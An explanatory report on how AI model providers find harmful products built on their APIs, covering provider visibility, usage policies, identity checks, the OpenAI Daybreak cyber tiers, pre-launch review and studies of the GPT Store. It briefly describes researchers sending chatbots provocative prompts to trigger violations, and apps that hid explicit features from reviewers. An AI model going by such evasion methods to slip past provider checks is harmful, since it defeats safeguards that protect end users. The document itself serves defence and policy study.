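# How AI model providers detect and stop harmful products built on their APIs

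## How products are built on a model API and what the provider can see

Providers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, that run large AI models on their own computers and sell access to them. The buyer is often an integrator, a company or developer that puts the model inside its own product, such as a customer-service chat window or a tutoring app. The integrator's software sends requests to the model and receives its answers through an application programming interface, or API. The people who use the finished product, called end users, usually have no account with the provider and may not know whose model they are talking to.

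The provider's computers process the text that passes through the product, but its staff may never have seen the product. If the product defrauds people or endangers children, the provider's model contributes to the harm. The provider then has to learn of it from the traffic, the integrator or someone else, and decide how to respond.

### From the end user to the model

Suppose a small company makes a talking bear for six-year-olds. A child presses its paw and asks why the moon changes shape. The bear records the question and sends it to the toy maker's server, where software turns the speech into text. The software then adds the system prompt, which contains the toy maker's standing instructions for the model to act as a friendly bear, use short words and not discuss frightening things. Usually the software also adds the last few turns of the conversation so that the model can follow it.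 It sends all this to the provider with an API key, the secret code that identifies the paying account.

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes how the provider's system checks that the account is genuine and has permission to use the service, runs the model on the input and returns the result. The toy maker's software may filter or alter the answer before turning the text back into speech for the bear to play.

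If the company has sold eight thousand bears, they can all use the same API key, and the provider then sees one customer making many requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers a partial remedy called a safety identifier, a code that the integrator attaches to each request. The code is normally a hash, a scrambled string that stands in for a username or email address. With identifiers, the provider could tell whether forty alarming conversations came from forty bears or from one, but it still would not know the child's name or age. OpenAI recommends identifiers for products in which individuals interact with a model, but does not require them.

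The toy maker may also buy access through an intermediary, such as a cloud platform, gateway or reseller, in which case the provider can see much less. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who used its Claude models through Google's cloud gave it data such as the volume of a customer's use, but not the content. A provider can even have difficulty determining who is using its model. OpenAI had to investigate whether Alilo, a real toy maker, was sending any traffic over its API, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

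### What reaches the provider

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which govern direct access to its Gemini models, give a fairly full list of what Google collects from paying customers, including account information, billing history, IP addresses, the length of each prompt and response, and a record of when the safety filters triggered. Google also logs the prompts and responses themselves, including system instructions, for a limited period to detect breaches of its rules. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are automated models that label text as likely to break a rule. OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and responses out of those logs, with narrow exceptions.

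For the bear, with a direct account and default settings, the provider's view would be roughly this:

| What the provider receives | What it can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Account details and billing history | A company or personal name, an email address, a means of payment | Whether the name is genuine, and what the company sells |
| System prompt | That the model is to play a friendly bear for small children | Whether the toy in the shops matches the instructions |
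| Messages and answers | What the children ask and how the model replies | Whether the speaker is a child, a parent or a tester |
| Timing and volume | That use rises after school and at weekends | Why it rises |
| IP address | Where the toy maker's server is | Where the children live |
| Safety identifier, if the toy maker sends one | Which conversations belong together | Who the person is |

Providers would have much of this information even if they weren't looking for misuse. Javadi and colleagues suggest transaction records as a starting point for monitoring. They examined the prices of three large providers' image services and found that all three charged by use, so each already had to count transactions.

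The provider does not see the toy's packaging, advertising, shop page or recommended age through the API, though it might learn more from these than from a week of logs. It can sometimes guess a user's age, because children freely mention theirs, but a guess is less reliable than a date of birth. It also cannot see what happens after it sends an answer. The toy maker may store the recordings or mix in answers from another company's model. If the bear suggests something dangerous and the child does it, the provider sees only that the conversation stopped, as it would if the child had gone to dinner.

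### Four kinds of harmful integration

A harmful integration is an API-based product that causes serious harm or breaks the provider's usage policy, whether by design or through carelessness. The term covers four different situations.

Some products are malicious by design. An integrator might build a service that writes fraudulent emails, or a toy bear whose real purpose is to coax family details out of children so the integrator can sell that information. The integrator knows what the product does and has a strong incentive to describe it as something else.

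Integrators who build careless products mean no harm. The toy maker wanted a pleasant bear, tested it for an afternoon, and never checked what it would say an hour into a conversation or how it would answer a question about knives. Such integrators often fix the fault once someone points it out.

Other products are lawful but use the model in a way the provider forbids. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit real-money gambling and political campaigning, both legal in many countries. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chat between a model and a consenting adult. The bear may also fall into this category, depending on which provider its maker uses. Google bars integrators from using the Gemini API in any service aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. Anthropic permits products for minors if they have extra safeguards, and OpenAI's Services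 Agreement of May 2025 required the consent of a parent or guardian.

The remaining kind is a legitimate product that someone else has hijacked. A thief may obtain the toy maker's API key and run an unrelated service on its account, or an end user may use a product for a purpose its maker never intended. In both cases the integrator is a victim, even though the account is in its name.

Each situation calls for a different response. Revoking access is appropriate for the fraudster. Doing the same to the careless toy maker would stop eight thousand bears from talking, when a better system prompt and a filter might have fixed the problem. If a customer's key has been stolen, revoking the customer's access punishes the victim, and the urgent step is to cancel the key and issue a new one. The first evidence may look the same in all three cases, so a provider that finds sexual content under a toy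 company's account has to determine whether it came from a predatory product, a badly tested one or a stolen key.

### Usage policies and the division of responsibility

A usage policy is the provider's published rules on what its models may do and for whom. Anthropic's policy has three layers. A set of prohibitions applies to everyone. For high-risk uses, such as medical advice or credit decisions, a qualified person must also review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person it concerns must know that AI was involved. Further guidelines cover particular kinds of product, including public-facing chatbots and products for minors.

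Anthropic applies its usage policy to paying customers, end users, and people who reach its models through cloud providers and authorised resellers. The policy therefore covers a six-year-old talking to a toy bear built on a Claude model, but in practice only the toy maker can enforce it with her.

OpenAI grants exceptions to some of its prohibitions case by case, each for a named partner and an agreed use. It also requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model to power its own features does not need that approval, so the bear would not need it.

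A contract makes these rules binding on the integrator. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the integrator use the model to power products for its own customers, and make it responsible for all activity under its account and for judging whether the model's output suits the purpose. The integrator must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the integrator, or any end user, is breaking the policy. OpenAI's agreement also makes the integrator responsible for what end users do through its application.

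The contracts also include an indemnity, which is the customer's promise to defend the provider and cover its costs if a third party sues. OpenAI's indemnity covers any claim related to the customer's application. Anthropic's covers claims related to the data that the customer and its end users send in, and to uses that break Anthropic's rules. If the bear injured a child without breaking any rule, OpenAI's indemnity would cover the claim more clearly than Anthropic's. Both clauses only divide costs between the two companies and don't determine whether the child's family can win a case against the provider.

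Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says the integrator is best placed to deal with a product's risks because it controls the product's design, user base and flow of content. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. This is hard to dispute for a toy, since the toy maker chose the age on the box and can test the bear in a way that the provider cannot. Anthropic asks organisations that serve minors to use safeguards such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring, and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It says it will audit these organisations periodically and may suspend those that have a high rate of violations and do not improve.

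The argument is much weaker for products that are malicious by design. Their developers know the most about the product but also have the strongest reason to conceal what it does, and a contractual duty to follow the rules changes little. A promise to cover the provider's legal costs is also useful only if the developer has the money to pay them. Providers do not rely on the contract alone. In the same guidance that makes developers responsible, Anthropic states that it monitors API usage for violations and acts on them.

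### Judging a message and judging a product

Suppose the API receives the question "How do I light a match?" If it comes from a camping app for adults, a helpful answer is appropriate. If it comes from the bear, the same answer could lead to a house fire. The two requests may differ only in the system prompt, and if that prompt is vague, they may hardly differ at all.

Usage policies contain many such distinctions. Anthropic allows a product to explain an illness in general terms, but requires a qualified reviewer if the product diagnoses a particular person. It allows a security firm to search for weaknesses in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation, which may be in a signed letter that is never included in any request to the model. Javadi and colleagues make a similar point about object recognition, an older kind of service, which one customer might use to run a warehouse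 and another for video surveillance.

A provider that looks only at single messages can miss harmful products and flag legitimate ones. A romance scam may consist entirely of kind, well-written notes to lonely people, which a classifier would not flag, even though the sender is a fake persona who will eventually ask for money. A content-moderation company may send the model threats and slurs all day to have them labelled and removed, so its individual messages can look worse than the scammer's.

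To judge the product, the provider has to combine the messages with the system prompt, the pattern of use over time and facts from outside the traffic. None of these is conclusive. The integrator writes the system prompt and can leave things out of it, and Javadi and colleagues stress that patterns of use often indicate only possible misuse.

Providers can learn more about a product in four ways. They can run a know-your-customer check on the person or company behind the account. They can review the product before it launches. They can monitor its traffic for signs of harm, using classifiers and human investigators. They can also hear from outsiders, such as journalists, researchers and parents, who can use the product themselves.

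## Identity and business checks on API customers

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, and sometimes who owns it, before or after giving it access. Banks developed the practice to combat financial crime, and model providers have since adopted it. OpenAI began asking some API customers for government ID in April 2025, and Anthropic introduced a similar check a year later.

### What the customer submits

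If the company that makes the talking bear wants to move it to a newer OpenAI model, OpenAI may first ask the company to verify itself. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, one on the business and one on a person, and a customer may have to pass either or both.

For the business check, the toy maker gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. It also describes its activities or how it intends to use the models. It may have to upload official documents and show that the employee filling in the form is authorized to do so. OpenAI may then compare this information with business-registration or tax records, examine the documents and run "compliance or risk screening". It can approve the company, decline it or ask for more information.

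For the identity check, an employee photographs a physical, unexpired government ID and may also have to take a selfie that matches the ID's portrait. OpenAI refuses photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences and company badges, presumably because it wants evidence that the person taking the photo physically has the document.

Passing a check gives a customer access to particular models or features, and approval for one does not necessarily carry over to another. OpenAI gives no expiry date for a successful check, so the toy maker would most likely face a new one when it requested another model or feature. If it failed, it would keep its existing access, and the bear would still work on the older model. A fraudster who failed would also keep existing access, so a harmful product that runs well enough on an ordinary model may never have to pass the check.

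OpenAI's first version of the check was simpler. It asked for a government ID from a supported country and let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI explained that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, but did not answer IT Brew's question about which threats it had in mind. Analysts at the research firm Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected the check to help OpenAI block developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single client organisation. OpenAI has since tightened the limit on verifications to one account or organisation per person, and someone who tries to verify several may lose access.

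According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask customers to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during what it calls routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. An individual submits a physical photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the ID images.

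Suspicion can also trigger the check. When it began, a spokesperson said it applied to a small number of cases in which Anthropic saw signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. That report described a measure for Claude's chatbot users, but integrators are subject to it through the business route, and their contracts already require them to cooperate. Anthropic may still ban an account that passes the check, for reasons that include repeated policy violations, registration from an unsupported location and underage use, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*.

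Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models through general cloud accounts. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 how cloud companies identify their customers, respondents said the companies collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a means of payment. Microsoft also lets a business customer connect its own staff login system, which helps the customer control which employees use the model but doesn't show Microsoft whether the customer is honest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Nvidia promises KYC screening for users with high output needs, but gives Nvidia zero for evidence that its containment measures, including this screening, would be sufficient.

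### Where the customer is and who owns it

Anthropic does not sell to customers in certain countries, including China. Companies from those countries were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might also use Claude's answers to train competing models.

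Checking a company's address is not enough to apply the ownership rule. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, described a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that companies use to get around controls and acquire US technology. Such a subsidiary can have a genuine registration number and a local director with a valid passport, so Anthropic has to trace its full chain of owners. The documents Anthropic tells organisations to have ready include no record of ownership, so it would have to get that elsewhere.

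The rule also has little to do with what a customer builds. It blocks a harmless spelling app if a Beijing company owns most of the developer, but not a romance scam run by a firm in a permitted country. The rule may be reasonable for national security, but it does little to help providers find harmful integrations.

### Separate approval for riskier capabilities

A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to the people who repair software and to the people who attack it. OpenAI deals with this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes some of a model's refusals for customers it has vetted. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained extra tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak, and OpenAI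 divides access as follows:

| Level | Who can have it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations, after review | Fewer refusals of defensive security work on some general models |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, after a separate review | Fewer refusals on more of the general models, and the specialist model GPT-5.6 Cyber |
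| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with approval for this model | OpenAI's most restricted cyber model |

Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a business fills in an intake form, and Persona then emails the business's contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then checks whether the business is eligible and suitable, and may ask about its security expertise and planned defensive work. Buying more from OpenAI does not guarantee a place.

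After approval, an owner of the customer's account must still switch Daybreak on for a specific project, a compartment of the account with its own API keys. Only that project's keys give access. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, normally also accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered. These limits matter because someone could steal a key after the customer passes the one-time identity check. A thief who steals a key from another project, such as the customer's public chatbot, cannot use it to reach the cyber model.

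*Asymmetry by Design*, a proposal for giving cyber defenders earlier or fuller access to AI, had outlined much the same sequence in 2025. In that proposal, a defender applies, the developer or a third party investigates the organisation and sometimes its staff, and approved users log in with hardware security keys. OpenAI now requires individuals with Daybreak access to use such a key, though organisations follow their own rules.

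The most important condition for integrators is that OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a customer's internal security work and forbids reselling it, embedding it in a product or letting outside customers use it. OpenAI's most demanding identity check therefore covers customers who are not building anything for the public. A security company that wants to sell a service built on these capabilities has to apply to a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI reviews the company's interest and helps it build and test the product, including its safeguards.

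OpenAI also has a special access programme for life-science work that needs a less restricted version of its services. Neither programme relies on vetting alone. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, automated systems keep monitoring traffic to its high-risk cyber models and can suspend access while OpenAI investigates.

### Proposals to make checks compulsory

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks by companies that rent out computing power for AI. The checks would apply only above a threshold number of computing operations, which cloud companies could calculate from the chip-hours they already bill for. Above the threshold, a company would have to verify the customer, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile,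 and the government could tell it to refuse service. Egan and Heim preferred this to a blanket ban on cloud access for Chinese firms because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

The scheme was aimed at the training of powerful new models. A footnote excludes inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The toy maker only runs inference on someone else's model, so the scheme would not cover it.

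In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would require US companies that rent out servers and storage to run a customer identification programme and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. Anyone who became an owner later would have to be identified in the same way.

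The proposal is less strict than OpenAI's current checks in that it lets the cloud company decide whether to rely on documents or other evidence. The department dropped the idea of verifying national ID numbers because it considered this too burdensome. The proposal also requires a way for honest customers who fail the check to seek redress.

The rule would probably not apply to model APIs. It covers services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined", and an integrator sending questions to a finished model does not do that. If the toy maker rents a server to turn children's speech into text, the rule would cover the server but not the model that generates the answers. The definition's limits are less clear, because the department wanted it to be broad and included services such as content delivery networks. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure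 companies, objected that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope".

The proposal has not become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. It drew its authority from two executive orders. The government has revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the parts about AI training. The 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks, rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The president renewed that emergency for another year in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

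A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), did take effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip foundries to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It is meant to stop companies headquartered in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule's licence requirement begins above a set amount of computing power, counted across linked data centres. The rule covers chips and bulk computing, and does not create an identity check for ordinary API accounts.

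*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why a scheme designed for training is hard to transfer to API access. The customers who train large models are few, large and easy to identify, and their jobs run for a long time. API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. A provider can still verify each account once, however many requests it sends. But a verified customer may be passing on the words of thousands of unverified people, as the toy maker does with its eight thousand bears.

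### What a successful check establishes

If the toy maker passes, OpenAI has good reason to believe that the company exists and that a real employee applied on its behalf. This matters most after a ban. A banned customer could return the same afternoon if it needed only an email address and a card. If it needs verified access, it also has to find a person whose ID it has not used before, and perhaps another registered company. The Commerce Department gave similar reasons for its cloud rule, saying that attackers abandon one rented server and quickly move to another. Forrester also expected Anthropic's checks to deter some hackers and make it easier to link a user's activity across accounts. These expectations are reasonable, but nobody has yet supported them with measurements.

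These checks provide little information about the product. A respectable company with honest directors can still sell a toy bear that tells a child where to find matches. OpenAI may ask about intended use, but applicants describe that use themselves. The checks also don't protect against stolen accounts. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals simply hijack accounts that have already passed. She said that relying on checks at sign-up gives "a false sense of security", and recommended also watching for abnormal behaviour.

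Determined people also find ways through the check itself. Some respondents told the Commerce Department that its rule would fail because malicious actors were savvy enough to avoid identity verification. Student and startup programmes may be a particular problem, since their free credits and light checks plausibly attract people who are neither students nor startups. Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access* quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic listed "strengthened verification for educational and startup accounts" among its defences against firms that copy its models. Didit sells verification services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

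States are even harder to keep out. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing AI at the point of use, across monitoring, verification and enforcement, and judged none of them adequate against a company backed by a government's resources.

Advocates of KYC often point to its use in banking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its use for AI computing "a natural extension of its success in finance" but gives no measure of that success. In November 2026, the US Treasury proposed changes to the rules under which banks identify the owners of business customers. Its announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), described the checks as integral to fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, but it also gave no estimate of how much of either they prevent.

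The proposal is still useful for deciding when to repeat a check. Banks once had to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opened another account. The Treasury has suspended that requirement and now wants to make the change permanent, while confirming that banks may ask for more when they see a risk. Regulators with long experience of KYC have thus moved away from repeating checks automatically. OpenAI and Anthropic take a similar approach, repeating checks when a customer wants a new capability or behaves suspiciously.

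In other ways the comparison with banking is weak. The law requires banks to identify owners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves whom to check and how thoroughly. Identity checks are also more useful to a bank, because knowing whose money it is handling may be enough to decide whether it can accept the customer. A model provider wants to know what a product does to the people who use it, which a passport doesn't show. Cloud hosting is a closer match, because cloud companies also rent out a general tool without seeing what customers build with it. But the US rule that might have produced some results there never came into force.

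### What checks cost honest customers

Small integrators are the most likely to struggle with verification. A large company can find its registration certificate and an employee with a passport, but a lone developer may have no registered business or may come from a country whose documents OpenAI does not accept. Singh reported in *Business Standard* in April 2025 that OpenAI did not promise eligibility to every organisation. A consultant who runs accounts for several clients can personally verify only one of them.

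Some customers fail identity checks without learning why. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that Persona had confirmed their documents on 8 August 2025 but OpenAI still refused access, and said they had begun to look at competitors. One post can't show how common this is, but the complaint is believable because, according to OpenAI's guidance, staff cannot manually override a result, the company gives no further details of a decision, and only some customers can retry or appeal. Anthropic lets people try several times and then contact its staff.

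Customers also have to trust a company they did not choose with copies of their documents and with face scans, which can't be replaced if they leak. A critic in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, another forum thread, worried about where biometric data would go if the vendor went bankrupt or was hacked. Anthropic says that Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention, and that Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems or train models on them. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* pointed out that Anthropic does not say how long Persona keeps them. The article also cited a warning from the US Government Accountability Office about sensitive identity data becoming concentrated among vendors.

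A business applying for Daybreak must complete the intake form and pass Persona's check and OpenAI's review before it can configure anything. That wait could make the programme useless to a security team in the middle of an attack, unless the team had applied before the attack began. The toy maker would face a shorter process, and its bear could keep running on the old model in the meantime.

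## Reviewing a product before it launches

In a pre-launch review, the provider examines a proposed product before allowing it to go live. The review can show what the product does, while an identity check can show only who makes it. OpenAI once required a review for every product built on its API, but dropped the requirement in March 2023. Most integrators can now launch without anyone at the provider looking at what they have built.

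### OpenAI's production review

OpenAI launched its API in 2020 to sell access to GPT-3, a model that generates text. Developers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed them before they could experiment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). A developer who wanted to release a product had to apply again, using a pre-launch review form.

On this form, OpenAI asked for the developer's company, website and LinkedIn page, a product description of up to five lines, and an idea of how heavily the product would use the model. It also asked who the customers would be and how long each input and answer could get. Developers had to explain how they would reduce risks, for example by limiting the number of requests, filtering content or having a person check the output. They could share a few example prompts instead of every prompt.

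The most useful item was probably a video of the product in use. It could last up to two minutes per feature and had to show several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. The toy maker might have filmed its bear explaining the moon and then refusing to explain how to light a match. OpenAI would have learned that the product was a toy and seen it handle a bad question, but the toy maker would have chosen that question.

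OpenAI typically replied within two business days. It could approve the product, ask for more information or, in some cases, turn it down. It later replaced this form with a simpler one.

By March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3 and tens of thousands of developers on its platform. It said that before applications went into production, it reviewed them all and required safety measures such as rate limits, user verification or human oversight. It also tried to break some applications to find their vulnerabilities. The figure of 300 covers products in use, not how many developers applied or were rejected.

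OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API in November 2021 but kept the product review (OpenAI, 2021). It also banned adult content on the API because its systems could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president for products and partnerships, told Axios that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low".

### Why OpenAI ended the review

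TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* reports that a spokesperson explained the change by saying that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved" and that OpenAI's monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. Instead of having developers wait for approval of an idea "in concept", OpenAI would identify problem apps from their traffic and investigate them.

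The approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary. If OpenAI approved 97 of every 100 applications and nearly all the applicants were honest, the review made 97 developers wait in order to stop three. But the form may also have kept dishonest developers from applying, since few people would want to send OpenAI a video of their scam. In that case, the high approval rate would be a sign that the review was working. The review may also have missed several harmful products among the 97 because their videos were convincing.

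We can't tell these explanations apart because there is no published information on how many approved products OpenAI later shut down, why it rejected the others, or whether misuse rose after March 2023. Welinder's comment doesn't settle the question either. He was describing a period when OpenAI reviewed every product, so the low rate may have been partly a result of the review, and he could only count the misuse that OpenAI had noticed.

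The second reason is more persuasive, because monitoring can reveal what a product does after launch and a form cannot. But the form gave OpenAI information that is missing from the traffic, such as what the product looked like and who was meant to buy it. It also included a written statement of purpose, which investigators could compare with the product's later behaviour. And monitoring can only detect a harmful product once people have started using it.

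OpenAI had commercial reasons to drop the review too. It made the change on the day it opened the API for ChatGPT, when it could expect many more applicants, and TechCrunch pointed out that an automated system would let it approve more of them. Staff who could answer a few hundred developers within two days might not have kept up. That is a good reason not to review every product by hand, but OpenAI could still have required the form for products aimed at children, for instance, and let the spelling apps launch without it.

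### Where advance review survives

OpenAI still requires advance approval for products that resell direct access to its models or use its restricted cyber capabilities, but not for ordinary products.

In June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition tools and explain how they planned to use them. It has also used an application form for customers who want to loosen the content filters on the OpenAI models it sells. In both cases Microsoft considers the intended use as well as the customer's identity, as OpenAI did in its old review. But the forms apply only to the restricted service or setting, like OpenAI's identity checks.

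Anthropic sets extra requirements for high-risk uses, such as human review of medical advice. The integrator is responsible for meeting them and does not have to submit the product to Anthropic for approval before launch. If the integrator ignores the requirements, Anthropic may find out only later, through an audit, its own monitoring or a complaint.

The toy maker could therefore put its bear on sale without a review by OpenAI or Anthropic, though it would have to follow their rules on products for minors.

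### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI still reviews products in its GPT Store, a marketplace for custom chatbots called GPTs. A builder writes instructions for ChatGPT, can add reference files or connections to outside services, and publishes the result. GPTs run inside ChatGPT rather than on the API, so OpenAI hosts the chatbot and has the builder's instructions. This makes a GPT much easier for OpenAI to review than a toy whose software runs on someone else's server.

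People created more than three million GPTs in the two months after OpenAI introduced them in November 2023, according to *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI used automated checks, human reviewers and user reports to find GPTs that broke its rules, but some still appeared within two days of the GPT Store's opening.

Shen and colleagues searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words, repeating the search every two weeks from March to October 2024. They collected 755,297 GPTs, used a language model to score them, and had people review the results. They identified 2,051 that openly broke OpenAI's rules in their names, descriptions or suggested opening questions. These were only about 0.3% of the total, but OpenAI could have found them from the public listings alone.

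When Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 of these GPTs to OpenAI, 1,316 disappeared within two weeks, the largest removal of misused GPTs in their data. OpenAI was evidently willing to act on many violations that its own review had missed or not yet reached. Five builders recreated their GPTs after OpenAI removed the originals.

Cost alone does not fully explain the misses, because a company of OpenAI's size could pay people to review all 755,297 GPTs once. At ten minutes per GPT, that would take about 126,000 hours, or a year's work for around 70 people. Updates are a harder problem, because builders kept changing their GPTs and each change might need another review.

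GPTs that hid their purpose were harder to find. Shen and colleagues checked the web domains associated with GPTs against VirusTotal, a service that identifies dangerous sites, and found 50 malicious domains linked to 446 GPTs. Most of the domains were labeled as phishing or malware, and some of the GPTs posed as legitimate services such as new trading platforms. A reviewer could read such a chatbot's description and see nothing wrong, because the danger was on the website the chatbot led to.

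*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) includes a manual review and describes how a search for "girlfriend" brought up several romantic chatbots even though OpenAI had banned them. Hou, Zhao and Wang's *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) analyses chatbots from OpenAI's store and five others, including Poe and Character.AI. In *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues sent GPTs prompts meant to provoke violations and had a language model judge the replies.

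| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* | 1,000 GPTs | Manual review | 8 misused (0.8%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 GPTs | Automated scoring of listings, with human review | 2,051 misused (0.3%) |
| Hou and colleagues | 786,036 chatbots from six stores | Automated analysis of listings and behaviour | 15,146 with misleading descriptions (1.9%); 15,996 that produced harmful content (2.0%) |
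| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs | Provocative prompts, judged by a language model | 58.7% with signs of a violation |

The last figure is so much higher mainly because Rodriguez and colleagues chose categories where violations seemed likely and then tried to cause them. It does not mean that more than half the store was harmful. They traced most of the violations to the underlying model rather than to anything the builder had added. Reviewing the builder's instructions would not have prevented those violations, but a reviewer who questioned the chatbot might have noticed them.

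The low figures, by contrast, can miss violations. Shen and colleagues counted GPTs that advertised their own violations, so the 2,051 would not include a romance scam with an innocent description. These studies establish that OpenAI's review let through some obvious violations, but not how many it stopped, because researchers could only examine GPTs already in the store.

### Hidden features in Apple's and Google's app stores

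Apple and Google also review apps before listing them, but a *WIRED* investigation published in November 2026 found that a large group of harmful apps had passed. They belonged to a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps, many of which posed as everyday services such as language tutors and workout coaches. Under certain conditions, the apps opened a hidden page where users could turn photographs of real people into sexually explicit images and videos. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the investigation at length.

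Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, examined the apps' code. Each newly installed app contacted a server, which determined whether the app showed its innocent version or its explicit one. Bouchaud found no complete list of the factors behind this choice, but one appeared to be whether the user had come from an ad on Meta's platforms.

AI Forensics identified 444 app records, but the apps were not all available at once. 林 (2026) reported in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* that 27 were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's App Store on 11 September 2026. Apple removed 19 apps after *WIRED* sent it the relevant domains. Google had removed most of the apps before *WIRED* contacted it, which suggests that its checks after approval worked better than its first review. Google did not respond to *WIRED*'s request for comment.

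Apple said that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later changed the website from which each app drew its content (Gangwar, 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). If so, even a careful reviewer would have found nothing to object to. Bouchaud's findings suggest that a reviewer who installed an app in the ordinary way could also have seen the innocent version while other people were using the explicit one.

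The investigation tests app-store review and does not show which AI models the apps used. The developers may have bought access from a provider or run a freely available model on their own computers, so the investigation is not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other API provider failed to notice the apps.

Apple had already tightened its rules on 16 October, about two weeks before *WIRED* published. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple added nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI, to the content that apps must guard against. Apple also introduced rule 2.5.19, which prohibits apps from hiding their purpose during review and revealing harmful features afterwards. Developers who break this rule can lose both the app and their place in Apple's developer programme, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln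 gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026).

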